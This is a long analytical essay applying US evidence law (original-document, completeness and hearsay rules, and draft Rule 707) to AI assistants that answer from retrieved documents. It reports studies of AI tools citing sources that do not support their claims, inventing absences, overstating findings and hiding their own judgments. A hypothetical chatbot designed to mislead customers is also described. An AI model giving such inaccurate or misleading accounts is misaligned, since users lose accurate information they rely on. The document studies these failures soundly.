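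The hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent quoted earlier count answers that were wrong or misgrounded. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65 percent of its answers both correct and properly cited. The figure for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was about 42 percent, and it hallucinated on a third of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated much less often than Westlaw, but mainly because 62 percent of its answers were incomplete. About half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

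All of these products had real legal sources to draw on. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. The description came from the opinion's background section.

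The tests ran from March to May 2024, and the definitions and examples have aged better than the percentages.

### Medical answers and the news

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a tool that tests the same thing in medicine. It splits an answer into statements and checks whether at least one of the sources supports each. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that, across seven models, 50 to 90 percent of answers contained something the cited sources did not fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support.

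According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an earlier version of the study found that a similar share of statements from GPT-4 with retrieval, 30 percent, were unsupported, and that nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. If unsupported statements were spread randomly across answers, an answer with five statements would have only about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of being fully supported. More than half were, so either the answers were very short or the unsupported statements clustered in some of them. If they clustered, a fully supported answer to one question is weak evidence that the next answer will be fully supported.

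The tool relied on GPT-4 to judge support, and the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reported that GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88 percent of the time. If every disagreement were GPT-4's mistake, and it erred at the same rate whether or not a source supported the claim, a measured rate of 30 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 24 percent.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists checked the answers by hand. Of 2,709 answers, 45 percent had at least one significant problem, and 31 percent had a significant problem with sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT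 and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. The average for the three assistants other than Gemini was about 18 percent.

The sourcing figure covers more than citation support, because it includes answers with no sources. The questions also asked assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most users would not request. Still, the most basic failure was a link to a page that did not contain the claim. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such links "ceremonial citations."

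Some of the errors are the kind that the original-document rule exists to prevent. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes an answer in which ChatGPT said Jordan Bardella, a possible French presidential candidate, lacked "experience," when the source had suggested he lacked "preparation," a different criticism. In another case, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in May 2025 while citing a page that reported his death and his successor's election. That answer seems to have come from somewhere other than the cited page.

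### Measurements from 2026

Researchers have known about unsupported citations in AI search since at least 2023, when Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited early products. The latest studies cover newer systems and far more claims, but their results vary widely.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also tested models directly. The researchers divided answers into claims and had AI judges compare each claim with the pages the search found. The citation immediately after a claim supported it for 30 to 46 percent of claims. Between 14 and 53 percent of claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any page found. Invented links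 were rare, at 1 to 2 percent.

Claims with no support in the pages were also less accurate. For ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Claims supported by uncited pages scored 3.33, so they are a milder problem, though a reader who clicks the link provided will still see the wrong page.

Two studies of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, found very different rates of unsupported claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims against the cited pages and found that about 11 percent lacked sufficient support, according to a survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) looked at 3,474 overviews on medical topics. The cited text did not support 53 percent of the 12,175 statements with a citation that its software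 could score.

The gap may be partly due to subject matter, and partly to how the studies defined support. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* accepted a claim if a reader could infer it from a cited page, and counted it as a failure if the pages contradicted it, conflicted with each other or did not address it. The medical study used a model called HallOumi to estimate the probability that the cited text supported each statement. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts in the first study, and the other two verdicts overstated the support for claims that had some. This is a good reason to trust the study's labels under its own definition of support, but a doctor who needs the exact dose would reasonably want a stricter definition.

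*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions and checked whether the papers they cited supported their claims. Among citations to papers that exist, one AI judge rated 13 percent of DeepSeek-V4's, 20 percent of Qwen3.6's and 57 percent of GLM-5.1's as not supporting the claim, although GLM-5.1 had only 97 citations to check. A second judge gave a higher rate for GLM-5.1 and lower rates for the other two. Both judges read only each paper's title and abstract, so they could not have seen support that appeared only in the full text. A court would not let a witness who had read only the abstract testify to what the paper contained.

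Models can do well when they have the right document and a narrow task. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by another Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Turbo first extracted the relevant information from journal articles into a fixed structure, then answered eight questions about the articles with 86 to 98 percent accuracy. Finding and citing a page on the open web is a different test, but this result suggests that many failures come from the steps before and after reading rather than from an inability to read.

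### The rule applied to the contract

The manager is asking what one document says, so her assistant should answer from the signed contract. The PDF is an original if the parties signed it electronically. An accurate scan of a paper contract is a duplicate, which is nearly as good. The employee's email and the AI summary are secondary evidence. The supplier's web page covers a different agreement, so it is not secondary evidence of this one.

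Similarity search does not make this distinction, but a designer could add a step that detects when a question is about a particular document, finds the governing version, and uses other passages only to help locate it. The assistant could still quote the email if the manager asked what her colleagues believed about the contract.

Copying the rule exactly would leave a gap, though, because the drafters' notes allow a witness to testify, without producing the records, that she examined them and found no mention of something. This makes sense if she read all the records, but an assistant that has retrieved five passages has examined very little. If the manager asks whether the contract bars her company from hiring the supplier's staff, and none of the five passages mentions hiring, the assistant would be guessing if it answered "no".

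The EBU found a worse version of this error. Perplexity found nothing in a Georgian broadcaster's coverage about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk, and reported that the broadcaster said he had not made one. An AI system should have to read a whole document before claiming that it omits something, which is a stricter standard than Rule 1002 sets for people.

### Whether machines have fewer excuses

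A litigant may need a subpoena and several months to obtain a document. An assistant connected to the company's archive can open it in about a second, so its relying on the email seems harder to justify. This argument is convincing for the contract, because forty pages at 500 words a page come to about 20,000 words, and current models can easily process that many at once.

On the web, the duty is practical if it covers only the pages an answer cites. In the data Amani and colleagues collected, ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 43 pages for each user request, while its answers cited about four. At 2,000 words a page, that is 86,000 words to read for all the pages returned, compared with about 8,000 for the cited ones.

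Paywalls are the clearest counterexample. A court can order a third party to hand over a document, but an assistant cannot make a newspaper open its archive, so the second excuse in Rule 1004 may apply to a machine more often than to a litigant. The EBU report includes an answer in which Gemini relied on a Wikipedia page that cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article, leaving the reader no free way to find out where the claim had started.

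Deleted pages are also common. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which 27 percent of URLs were inaccessible, removed or not text. A system can guard against deletion by saving a copy of each page when it first reads it. An accurate copy would be as good as a duplicate, and a later deletion would not excuse misquoting the page. The deletion could still stop the reader from checking, unless the system shares its copy.

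Even when a file is available, a model may not get the right words from it. Scanning can introduce errors, and reading a PDF in the wrong order can mix its columns or merge a definition with a neighboring clause. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems in a collection of 278,021 pages of legislation and policy. Rule 1001 covers this well, because it accepts computer output only if it accurately reflects the data. When the extracted text looks garbled, the assistant should go back to an image of the page.

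Length is a harder limit, since no current model can process a collection of that size at once. The system has to find the right passages first, which is often more difficult than reading them. AI-Voyager found 83 percent of the evidence it needed within fifteen passages on questions that required locating the documents, and 99 percent on a test where the documents were fixed in advance. The system also checks each statement in its draft answer and searches again if one lacks support. Without that check, it found 76.5 percent of the evidence, rather than 83, on the questions that required locating the documents.

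By analogy with the third excuse, if the contract is on the manager's laptop and not in the archive, the assistant can ask her to upload it. If she prefers a quick answer based on the email, she has chosen the lower standard herself. Under the fourth excuse, the system would not have to open a document that has little effect on the answer.

A system also needs to verify its reasons for not producing a document. In the EBU study, ChatGPT told users that the German broadcaster ZDF had no information on the World Cup, although it did. The judge in *Seiler* spent seven days deciding whether such an excuse was genuine, but software can log each attempt to open a document and any error it returns. Readers need to be told the result, because few will check for themselves. In a study with 24 people, Gaikwad and colleagues found that citations made answers seem grounded but rarely led anyone to open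 the source.

Rule 1004 does not rank the substitutes for an unavailable original, but software would benefit from such a ranking. The drafters could rely on each party to offer its best proof and on an opponent to complain if it did not. Neither safeguard exists in a retrieval system. An assistant that cannot open the signed contract should look first for a final draft, then for the employee's email, and only then for a summary whose sources nobody recorded. It should also tell the manager which one it used.

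## Excerpts and summaries: when part of a document misleads

An assistant that opens the signed contract can still mislead the manager if it quotes clause 14 and leaves out clause 22. The document would be genuine and the quotation exact, so neither authentication nor the original-document rule would prevent this. US evidence law addresses this problem with one rule on excerpts and two on summaries.

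### The rule of completeness

Temple Law's *Rule 106* (2019) gives the example of an advertisement that quotes only the last word of a film review reading "nothing about this film is excellent." In court, when one party introduces all or part of a statement, the House Judiciary Committee's text of Rule 106 lets the other side introduce the rest, or a separate statement, if fairness requires the court to hear them together. If the company's lawyer read clause 14 to a jury, the supplier's lawyer could have clause 22 read immediately instead of waiting days for her own turn, when the jurors might already have made up their minds.

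The idea is much older than the Federal Rules. *Admission of Hearsay Through Rule 106* (2013) traces it to the common law and gives the example of Algernon Sidney, an English politician tried in the seventeenth century. Prosecutors read the court extracts from his unpublished writings. Sidney answered that the same method would convict King David of writing "there is no God," even though the psalm attributes those words to a fool.

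Until 2023, federal courts disagreed about what to do when the missing part was hearsay, roughly a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it says is true. Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello (2023), in *Evidence*, reprint the drafters' explanation of the amendment that settled the question. In their example, a murder defendant tells someone that he owned the murder weapon but sold it months before the killing. The prosecution offers only the first half. If it could use the hearsay rule to keep out the second half, the jury would wrongly believe he had admitted owning the weapon at the time of the killing. Under the amended rule, the court admits the second half despite a hearsay objection. In this case the jury may treat it as proof of the sale, because it corrects the false impression only if it is true.

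The amendment also extended the rule from writings and recordings to all statements, including unrecorded conversations. States do not have to adopt the amendment. The comment to Pennsylvania Courts' *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements* (2025) says that the state's version still requires a written or recorded statement and does not address hearsay.

A party has the right to complete a statement only if the excerpt created a false impression and the added part corrects it. A defendant who first denied a crime and later confessed cannot demand that the jury hear the denial merely because it contradicts the confession.

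### How splitting a document loses its conditions

A RAG system produces excerpts automatically when it splits documents into passages. Clause 14 on its own suggests that the company can leave on ninety days' notice, just as the first half of the defendant's statement suggests that he still owned the gun.

The assistant would also need the date of signing, because the two years in clause 22's exception run from then. That date may appear only beside the signatures on page forty. A similarity search will probably rank that passage low, because names and a date have almost nothing in common with a question about termination. Without the date, the assistant could explain the two-year condition but could not tell the manager that she has six months to wait.

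Leaving out a definition can mislead in a similar way. Suppose clause 1 defines "days" as business days. Ninety business days take eighteen weeks, or 126 calendar days, not counting public holidays. A manager who counted ninety calendar days back from her planned exit would send the notice about five weeks late.

Gaikwad and colleagues describe a real example from AI-Voyager, their system for searching legislation. A North Carolina bill on chatbots mentions user consent in one item of a list, but the words that make it a duty are in the sentence introducing the list. Splitting the bill into passages of a fixed number of words can separate the item from that sentence.

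### Putting the context back

AI-Voyager splits each document according to the document's structure. It keeps headings, list introductions and attached qualifications with their clauses, and repeats a list's introduction when the list continues into a new passage. It also adds up to two neighboring passages on each side of a very short one. These steps would fix the problem with the North Carolina bill but not the one with the supplier contract, where many pages separate the two clauses.

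Searching more than once can help with distant clauses. In AI-Voyager, a model judges after each search whether the passages answer the question and can issue another query. The system found 83 percent of the needed evidence, but only 73.7 percent without repeated searching. The strongest simpler system found 80.5 percent in a single pass, so the gain from the whole design was modest. Because every system searched the same passages, the comparison does not measure how much carefully splitting the documents contributed.

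In 2024, Anthropic tested another technique, in which a model writes a short note for each passage before the system indexes it. For example, a passage saying that revenue grew by 3 percent gets a note naming the company and the quarter. The notes reduced the share of relevant passages missing from the top twenty results from 5.7 to 3.7 percent, and to 2.9 percent when the system also used them in a keyword search.

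Averages like these can hide the error that Rule 106 addresses. If answering the manager's question requires clause 14, clause 22 and the signature page, a system that misses only clause 22 still scores 67 percent on that question, even though her answer is completely wrong.

Clause 22 of the contract mentions clause 14 by number, so an assistant that has found clause 14 could easily find clause 22 by searching the file for other references to clause 14. It could also just read all forty pages. Reading the whole document would often be practical in AI-Voyager's collection too, where the median document has nine pages, but one in twenty has more than 271 and the longest has 5,432.

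### When a summary counts as evidence

If the company sued over late deliveries, it might have 12,000 delivery records and want to show the jury one chart summarizing them. Rule 1006 allows this when the court cannot conveniently examine the records. The company must make the originals or duplicates available to the supplier at a reasonable time and place, so the supplier can do its own count. The underlying records must also be admissible, so a party cannot use a chart to bring in material the court would otherwise exclude.

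A 2024 amendment corrected two mistakes about these summaries, according to the notes in Capra and colleagues. Some judges had told juries that such a summary was not evidence, although its purpose is to replace records the jury will never read. Others had refused to admit a summary unless the records were also in evidence, or had excluded one because the records already were. Under the amended rule, the summary counts as evidence whether or not the records have been admitted. A judge can still exclude it under Rule 403 if it is inaccurate or argumentative.

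The same amendments created Rule 107 for illustrative aids, which help jurors follow the evidence but are not evidence themselves. No federal rule had set a standard for them, and the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2023) reported that the case law was unclear. *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*, by Glover, Patel and Yu, gives the example of a chart in a closing argument that showed where payroll and Venmo records supported a claim for 74 hours of work a week. Aids like this ordinarily stay out of the jury room, because jurors might give them too much weight without a witness or lawyer to explain them.

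The AI summary of the supplier contract would fail under Rule 1006, partly because forty pages are few enough to examine in court. Nobody recorded which documents the summary condenses, so the company could not make them available. If one of them was the employee's email, that email might be inadmissible. The summary's row on early termination is also inaccurate.

Rule 107 is a better model for summaries like this one. AI-Voyager already works much like this, treating only passages from the source documents as evidence and its summaries and mind maps as reading aids. An assistant that followed this principle could use the table to find the contract but could not cite the table in its answer.

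Readers must be able to trace a summary that does serve as evidence back to the original records. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to attach a record to each sentence it writes, identifying the tool result behind the sentence and labeling the sentence as a quotation, a compression or an inference. The trained model scored about 94 percent on the accuracy of these records, but the tests used questions about images instead of long documents. Readers could use the labels to decide which sentences to check first, since a compression has more room for error than a quotation. The labels would not help with clause 14, because the agent could correctly label it as a quotation.

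### Summaries of scientific papers

The best evidence on how AI summaries broaden their sources' claims comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared the conclusions in 4,900 summaries by ten models with those in the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles.

They counted three ways in which a conclusion could be too broad. A summary might drop the quantities and turn a result about particular people into a general claim, such as "parental warmth is protective." It might also change a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

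In one example, researchers concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety that was not in the researchers' conclusion.

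By this measure, 20 of the 100 original medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did, first after a plain request and then after a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

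Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and across the experiment it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this explanation. The Claude models were the exception throughout, showing no statistically significant difference from the original abstracts.

The study also compared the full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and found no significant difference in how often they contained broad conclusions. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with the experts' summaries. The paper calls this "nearly five times more likely," which is an overstatement because odds grow faster than probabilities. For example, ChatGPT-4o produced 65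 broad summaries, about three times the number of broad abstracts (20), but the odds were more than seven times as high.

Some of the changes they counted are also harmless. One original reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain type of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, which would mislead few readers. The human summaries also set a high standard, because specialists wrote them for other specialists. A university press office might have done much worse.

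### Newer models

Later models still distort what they summarize, although no 2026 study has repeated the same test on them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five collections of documents. Annotators who did not know which summaries were human ranked the human one higher in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and the collection.

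The human summaries scored higher on faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, while GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence. This is awkward for anyone relying on a summary, because a reader can judge coherence from the summary alone but needs the source to judge faithfulness.

Human writers also add outside facts to explain a subject. In the science news collection, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked claims only against the source, but their scores recovered when the researchers also checked against outside knowledge. A science reader may welcome these additions, but they would be a defect in a summary that replaces records under Rule 1006.

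In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve the certainty of a single sentence. They gave five mostly small models 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. When asked only to paraphrase the scientific findings, the models changed the stated certainty in 37.5 to 64 percent of cases. Rewriting the findings as newspaper reports raised the figure to 75 percent for the worst model. Most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One radiologist had offered lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a scan, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

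GPT-5.4 mini judged the changes. It agreed with the consensus of human raters better than the average rater did, but the raters often disagreed with one another, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

The two studies conflict on how to set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent, and recommended doing so. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next word, which is effectively the same setting, increased distortion of certainty in every model. Both findings may be right, because a claim's breadth and its certainty are different properties, but then no single setting preserves both. Instructions in the prompt reduced the distortion of certainty but did not eliminate it.

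Part of the cause may be that models rate general claims too highly. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models gave scientific conclusions and unquantified generalizations higher ratings than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such generalizations for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them.

### Finding someone to object

Rule 106 depends on an opponent who knows what was left out. The supplier's lawyer has read the whole contract, knows that clause 22 helps her client, and will object as soon as she hears clause 14 alone. The manager cannot object to her assistant's answer in the same way, because she asked the question to find out what the contract said.

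A second model that checks citations is not a good substitute. The statement "The company may terminate on ninety days' written notice" would pass AI-Voyager's check because clause 14 supports it. To find the omission, the checker has to read beyond the cited passage for anything that changes its meaning.

In a related test, Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether anyone had already studied particular research questions, then compared their claims about the papers they cited with an independent check of each paper. The models often claimed that a paper answered all or nearly all of a question when the paper differed from the question in several important ways. On questions drawn from newly accepted conference papers, 34 of 43 such claims were wrong.

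Zyskind then had the same models check each paper separately, with the full text where it was available. On questions he built by altering ones that published papers had answered, the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. On the conference questions, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. The same model can therefore be a useful opponent, even without a different interest, when it has the whole document and a narrower question.

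The check may still be necessary with better models. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was still open, but showed a larger gap between that judgment and their ordinary answers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 percent of the conference questions to be open but said so plainly in only 8 percent of its answers.

When Zyskind told models to state their judgment first, the share of clear answers rose only from 52 to 63 percent, because the descriptions of earlier work that followed still made the question sound partly answered. The share reached 92 percent with a fixed template that had the judgment first, then what the closest paper left unanswered. Rule 106 similarly requires the missing part to come in at the same time as the excerpt. The manager's assistant should put the two-year condition in the same sentence as the ninety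 days.

The rule's limits should also apply to the checker. If it added every definition and exception in the contract, the manager would have to find the important one herself. It should add a clause only if the answer would mislead her without it.

These tests were easier than the supplier's case in that the checker always knew which paper to read. Rule 106 covers "any other statement," including one in a separate document. If the two companies had signed a letter last month that removed clause 22, the manager could terminate now, and a model that had read all forty pages of the contract would still get the answer wrong. The supplier would have told its lawyer about the letter. An assistant would have to search the archive for later documents that mention the contract, and would miss the letter if nobody had filed it.

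## Hearsay, and whether an AI's own answer is a form of it

An assistant could quote the employee's email in full, from a genuine copy, and still be wrong to rely on it. The email is her account of what a contract allows, and nobody reading it can ask her what she meant or how she knew. Courts handle statements like this with the rule against hearsay.

### What counts as hearsay

Rule 801 defines hearsay as a statement that the person who made it, called the declarant, did not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. A statement can be spoken, written or a gesture, such as pointing at a suspect, as long as the declarant intends it to assert something. Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless one of about thirty exceptions applies.

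Whether a statement is hearsay depends on what a party wants to prove with it. Suppose a worker emails his manager that a warehouse shelf is about to fall, and a week later it falls on a visitor. The email is hearsay if the visitor offers it to prove that the shelf was unsafe, but not if she offers it to prove that the manager had received a warning, because he had received one whether or not the worker was right. A judge can admit the email as proof of the warning and tell the jurors not to treat it as proof of the shelf's condition. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) gives a simpler example. The words "it's cold out here," spoken after an accident, can show that the speaker was conscious, whether or not it was cold.

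The supplier contract is not hearsay when a party offers it to show what the two companies agreed. The companies created the right to leave under clause 14 when they signed the contract. The employee's email only reports that right.

### The four dangers

Edmund Morgan analyzed the weaknesses of secondhand reports in a 1948 article, and Laurence Tribe arranged them in a triangular diagram in 1974. A juror who accepts a statement as true makes two inferences, from the words to what the speaker believed, and from that belief to the fact. The first can be wrong if the speaker was insincere or ambiguous, and the second if the speaker's perception or memory was faulty.

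Any of these could explain the employee's email. She may have wanted to reassure a nervous colleague. "We can get out on ninety days' notice" could mean now or later in the five years. She may have written the email months after the negotiations, or been out of the room when the lawyers discussed clause 22.

If she testified, she would take an oath and risk prosecution for lying. The jury could watch her demeanor, and the supplier's lawyer could cross-examine her. Asking "Have you read clause 22?" might be enough to expose the mistake. Witnesses in court can also be insincere or forgetful, as Roth points out, but hearsay gives the other side fewer chances to discover that.

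The treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh in 1603 is the standard example of a trial without these safeguards. The main evidence against him was an accusation that Lord Cobham, his alleged accomplice, had made under questioning by the king's Privy Council. Prosecutors read it to the jury. Raleigh argued that Cobham had lied to save himself and, suspecting that Cobham would take it back, demanded that the judges call him to testify. They refused. Prosecutors also called a ship's pilot, who testified that a gentleman in Lisbon had told him Raleigh and Cobham would cut the king's throat before the coronation. Nobody could ask the gentleman how he knew. The jury convicted Raleigh, and the court sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court recounted Cobham's accusation in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), which strengthened criminal defendants' right to confront the witnesses against them.

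### When the answer drops the speaker

An assistant that has retrieved the email could accurately write, "An employee who attended the negotiations says we can end the contract on ninety days' notice." The manager would then have a reason to ask how the employee knew. If the assistant writes only "We can end the contract on ninety days' notice," the answer is false, and it presents the employee's belief as a fact about the contract.

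A check for citation support can easily miss this, because the email does contain the claim. The check would have to account for who made the claim. On its own, the email supports the claim that the employee believed the company could leave. How well it supports the claim that the company can leave depends on how reliable a source she is on the contract.

US courts prevent the same shortcut with Rule 602, which lets witnesses testify about something only if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that they have personal knowledge of it. A colleague who read the email has personal knowledge that the employee sent it and could say so in court, subject to the hearsay rule. But he could not testify that the contract allows termination on ninety days' notice, because all he knows about that is what the employee told him.

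Belem and colleagues' experiments on stated certainty come close to measuring this failure in AI systems. When a model presented a radiologist's possible explanation as the established cause, it also removed the sign that it was one doctor's opinion.

Designers can reduce the problem by storing each passage with its speaker, its date and the speaker's apparent source of knowledge. The assistant would then name the speaker whenever a passage reports a fact secondhand. It would not have to withhold the email, although a court might exclude it. According to Roth, the hearsay rule is already unpopular because it excludes so much relevant evidence. The email could also be the best available source if the manager asked what her colleagues believed when they signed, since the answer does not depend on whether their beliefs were true.

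### Whether a machine can be a declarant

The assistant's own answer is also an assertion that someone may accept as true, but it is not hearsay under Rule 801, which covers only statements by a person. Roth begins with a case on this point, *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Prosecutors charged a man with illegally reentering the United States, and he said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. One officer had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labeled marker north of the border. The Ninth Circuit said that the marker was a clear assertion and would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it. Because a program had placed it, the court left any doubts about its accuracy to the rules on authentication.

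Roth suggests that the drafters of modern evidence codes may have limited hearsay to statements by persons more because of bloodhounds than because of computers. An older treatise had described the dog as the real witness, and the drafters may have worried that this reasoning would exclude bloodhound evidence.

Her main argument is that the legal label matters less than whether an output is useful only if the machine is credible. A printout depends on the machine's credibility when it is offered to show a driver's blood alcohol level, but not when it is offered to show that the printer had ink. For outputs that depend on the machine's credibility, she identifies three "black box dangers," which correspond roughly to the hearsay dangers. The table adds examples for an AI assistant.

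| Danger in a person | Roth's counterpart in a machine | Possible example in an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Falsehood by design | A supplier builds a chatbot that steers customers away from the clauses on leaving |
| Ambiguity | Inarticulateness | "You can probably leave" gives no idea how probable |
| Faulty perception | Analytical error | The software drops the word "no" while extracting clause 22 |
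| Faulty memory | None | The model fills a gap with terms from similar contracts in its training data |

Roth's example of falsehood by design is the software that made Volkswagen's diesel cars report misleading emissions during tests. To illustrate ambiguity, she imagines a witness who says he is "damn sure" he has identified the robber. He means about 80 percent sure, but the jury assumes 99 percent. A diagnostic program that reports the "most likely" cause of death could mislead in the same way.

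She wrote before language models were in wide use and saw no machine equivalent of memory loss. That was reasonable for a breath-alcohol device, but a language model answering from its training data can go wrong much as a person's memory does.

Some defendants have argued that the programmer is the real declarant, which would require the programmer to testify. Roth rejects this because a programmer who designs a device to analyze blood has observed nothing about a particular sample. This is even clearer for the contract assistant, whose developers have never seen the contract and could not say whether its answer is right.

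Roth would give opponents more ways to test a machine, such as access before trial, its earlier outputs, and proof of errors or inconsistencies. She prefers this to a ban on risky machine evidence modeled on the hearsay rule. The hearsay rule depends on the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, which do not suit most machines. Courts also turned to machines partly because people are unreliable. She doubts that anyone could draft a ban that caught the dangerous systems without excluding accurate ones such as Google Earth.

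### Draft Rule 707

The advisory committee also doubts that hearsay law applies. Furman's reason is that the solution to hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

Taken literally, this argument supports the opposite conclusion. Raleigh could not cross-examine Cobham either, which is why a modern court would be reluctant to admit the accusation. A better version of the argument is that the hearsay rule gives a party a reason to bring the declarant to court. If there is no declarant to bring, the rule only excludes the output, however accurate it is.

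The committee therefore compares AI output to expert opinion. Under draft Rule 707, a party offering AI output without an expert witness would have to show that the output helps the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The May 2026 version also requires notice to the other side. It allows proof other than an expert's explanation only in exceptional circumstances, such as when validation tests and objective studies convincingly show a low error rate.

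The draft note suggests that judges consider whether someone has tested the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the other side can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert could still show that it is reliable by describing how developers trained the system and citing studies that show few errors.

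According to the note, the loss of cross-examination remains a concern even after a system passes these tests. The other side could present inconsistent outputs or contrary data, and the judge could warn jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings on the original draft and received more than 70 written comments. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already cover complex computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). That objection does not fully address the committee's concern, which is output offered when no expert testifies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's goals but predicted that its wording would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. In response to the fear that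 the rule would let AI evidence in without an expert, Roth said "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

Scope may be a harder problem. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad, and Roth proposed "computer-generated conclusions." The redraft refers to artificial intelligence instead, but defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition could cover much ordinary software.

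### Bellin's proposal

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School wants to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's summary, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He thinks the existing rules work well when an expert relies on AI or a party suspects a forgery, but leave a gap when an ordinary witness repeats what an AI system told her. For example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

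If another person had told the officer this, the hearsay rule would apply. Bellin would treat an AI's statement the same way and use the existing hearsay framework, which judges already know, to decide which AI statements courts should admit. His rule would not depend on whether the output resembles expert testimony.

The main weakness is that the exceptions were written with people in mind. The Haub Advocacy Blog argues that they assume human behavior and motives, so AI output often fails to meet their requirements. For example, courts trust many business records partly because employees have a duty to keep them accurately. An AI system can produce a record every day without any such duty. Judges might therefore exclude accurate output because no exception fits, or apply an exception where its rationale doesn't hold. Bellin, by contrast, calls the framework "surprisingly well-suited" to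 AI, but he would need to show this for each exception.

Roth describes a rule in English criminal law, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, under which a machine's representation that depends on information from a person is inadmissible unless someone proves that the information was accurate. HKU Law Research Blog's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) describes an article that applies the Act's hearsay rule to chatbots. Section 129's focus on inputs suits RAG particularly well, because if the manager's assistant relies on the employee's email, the accuracy of its answer depends on whether what she wrote was accurate.

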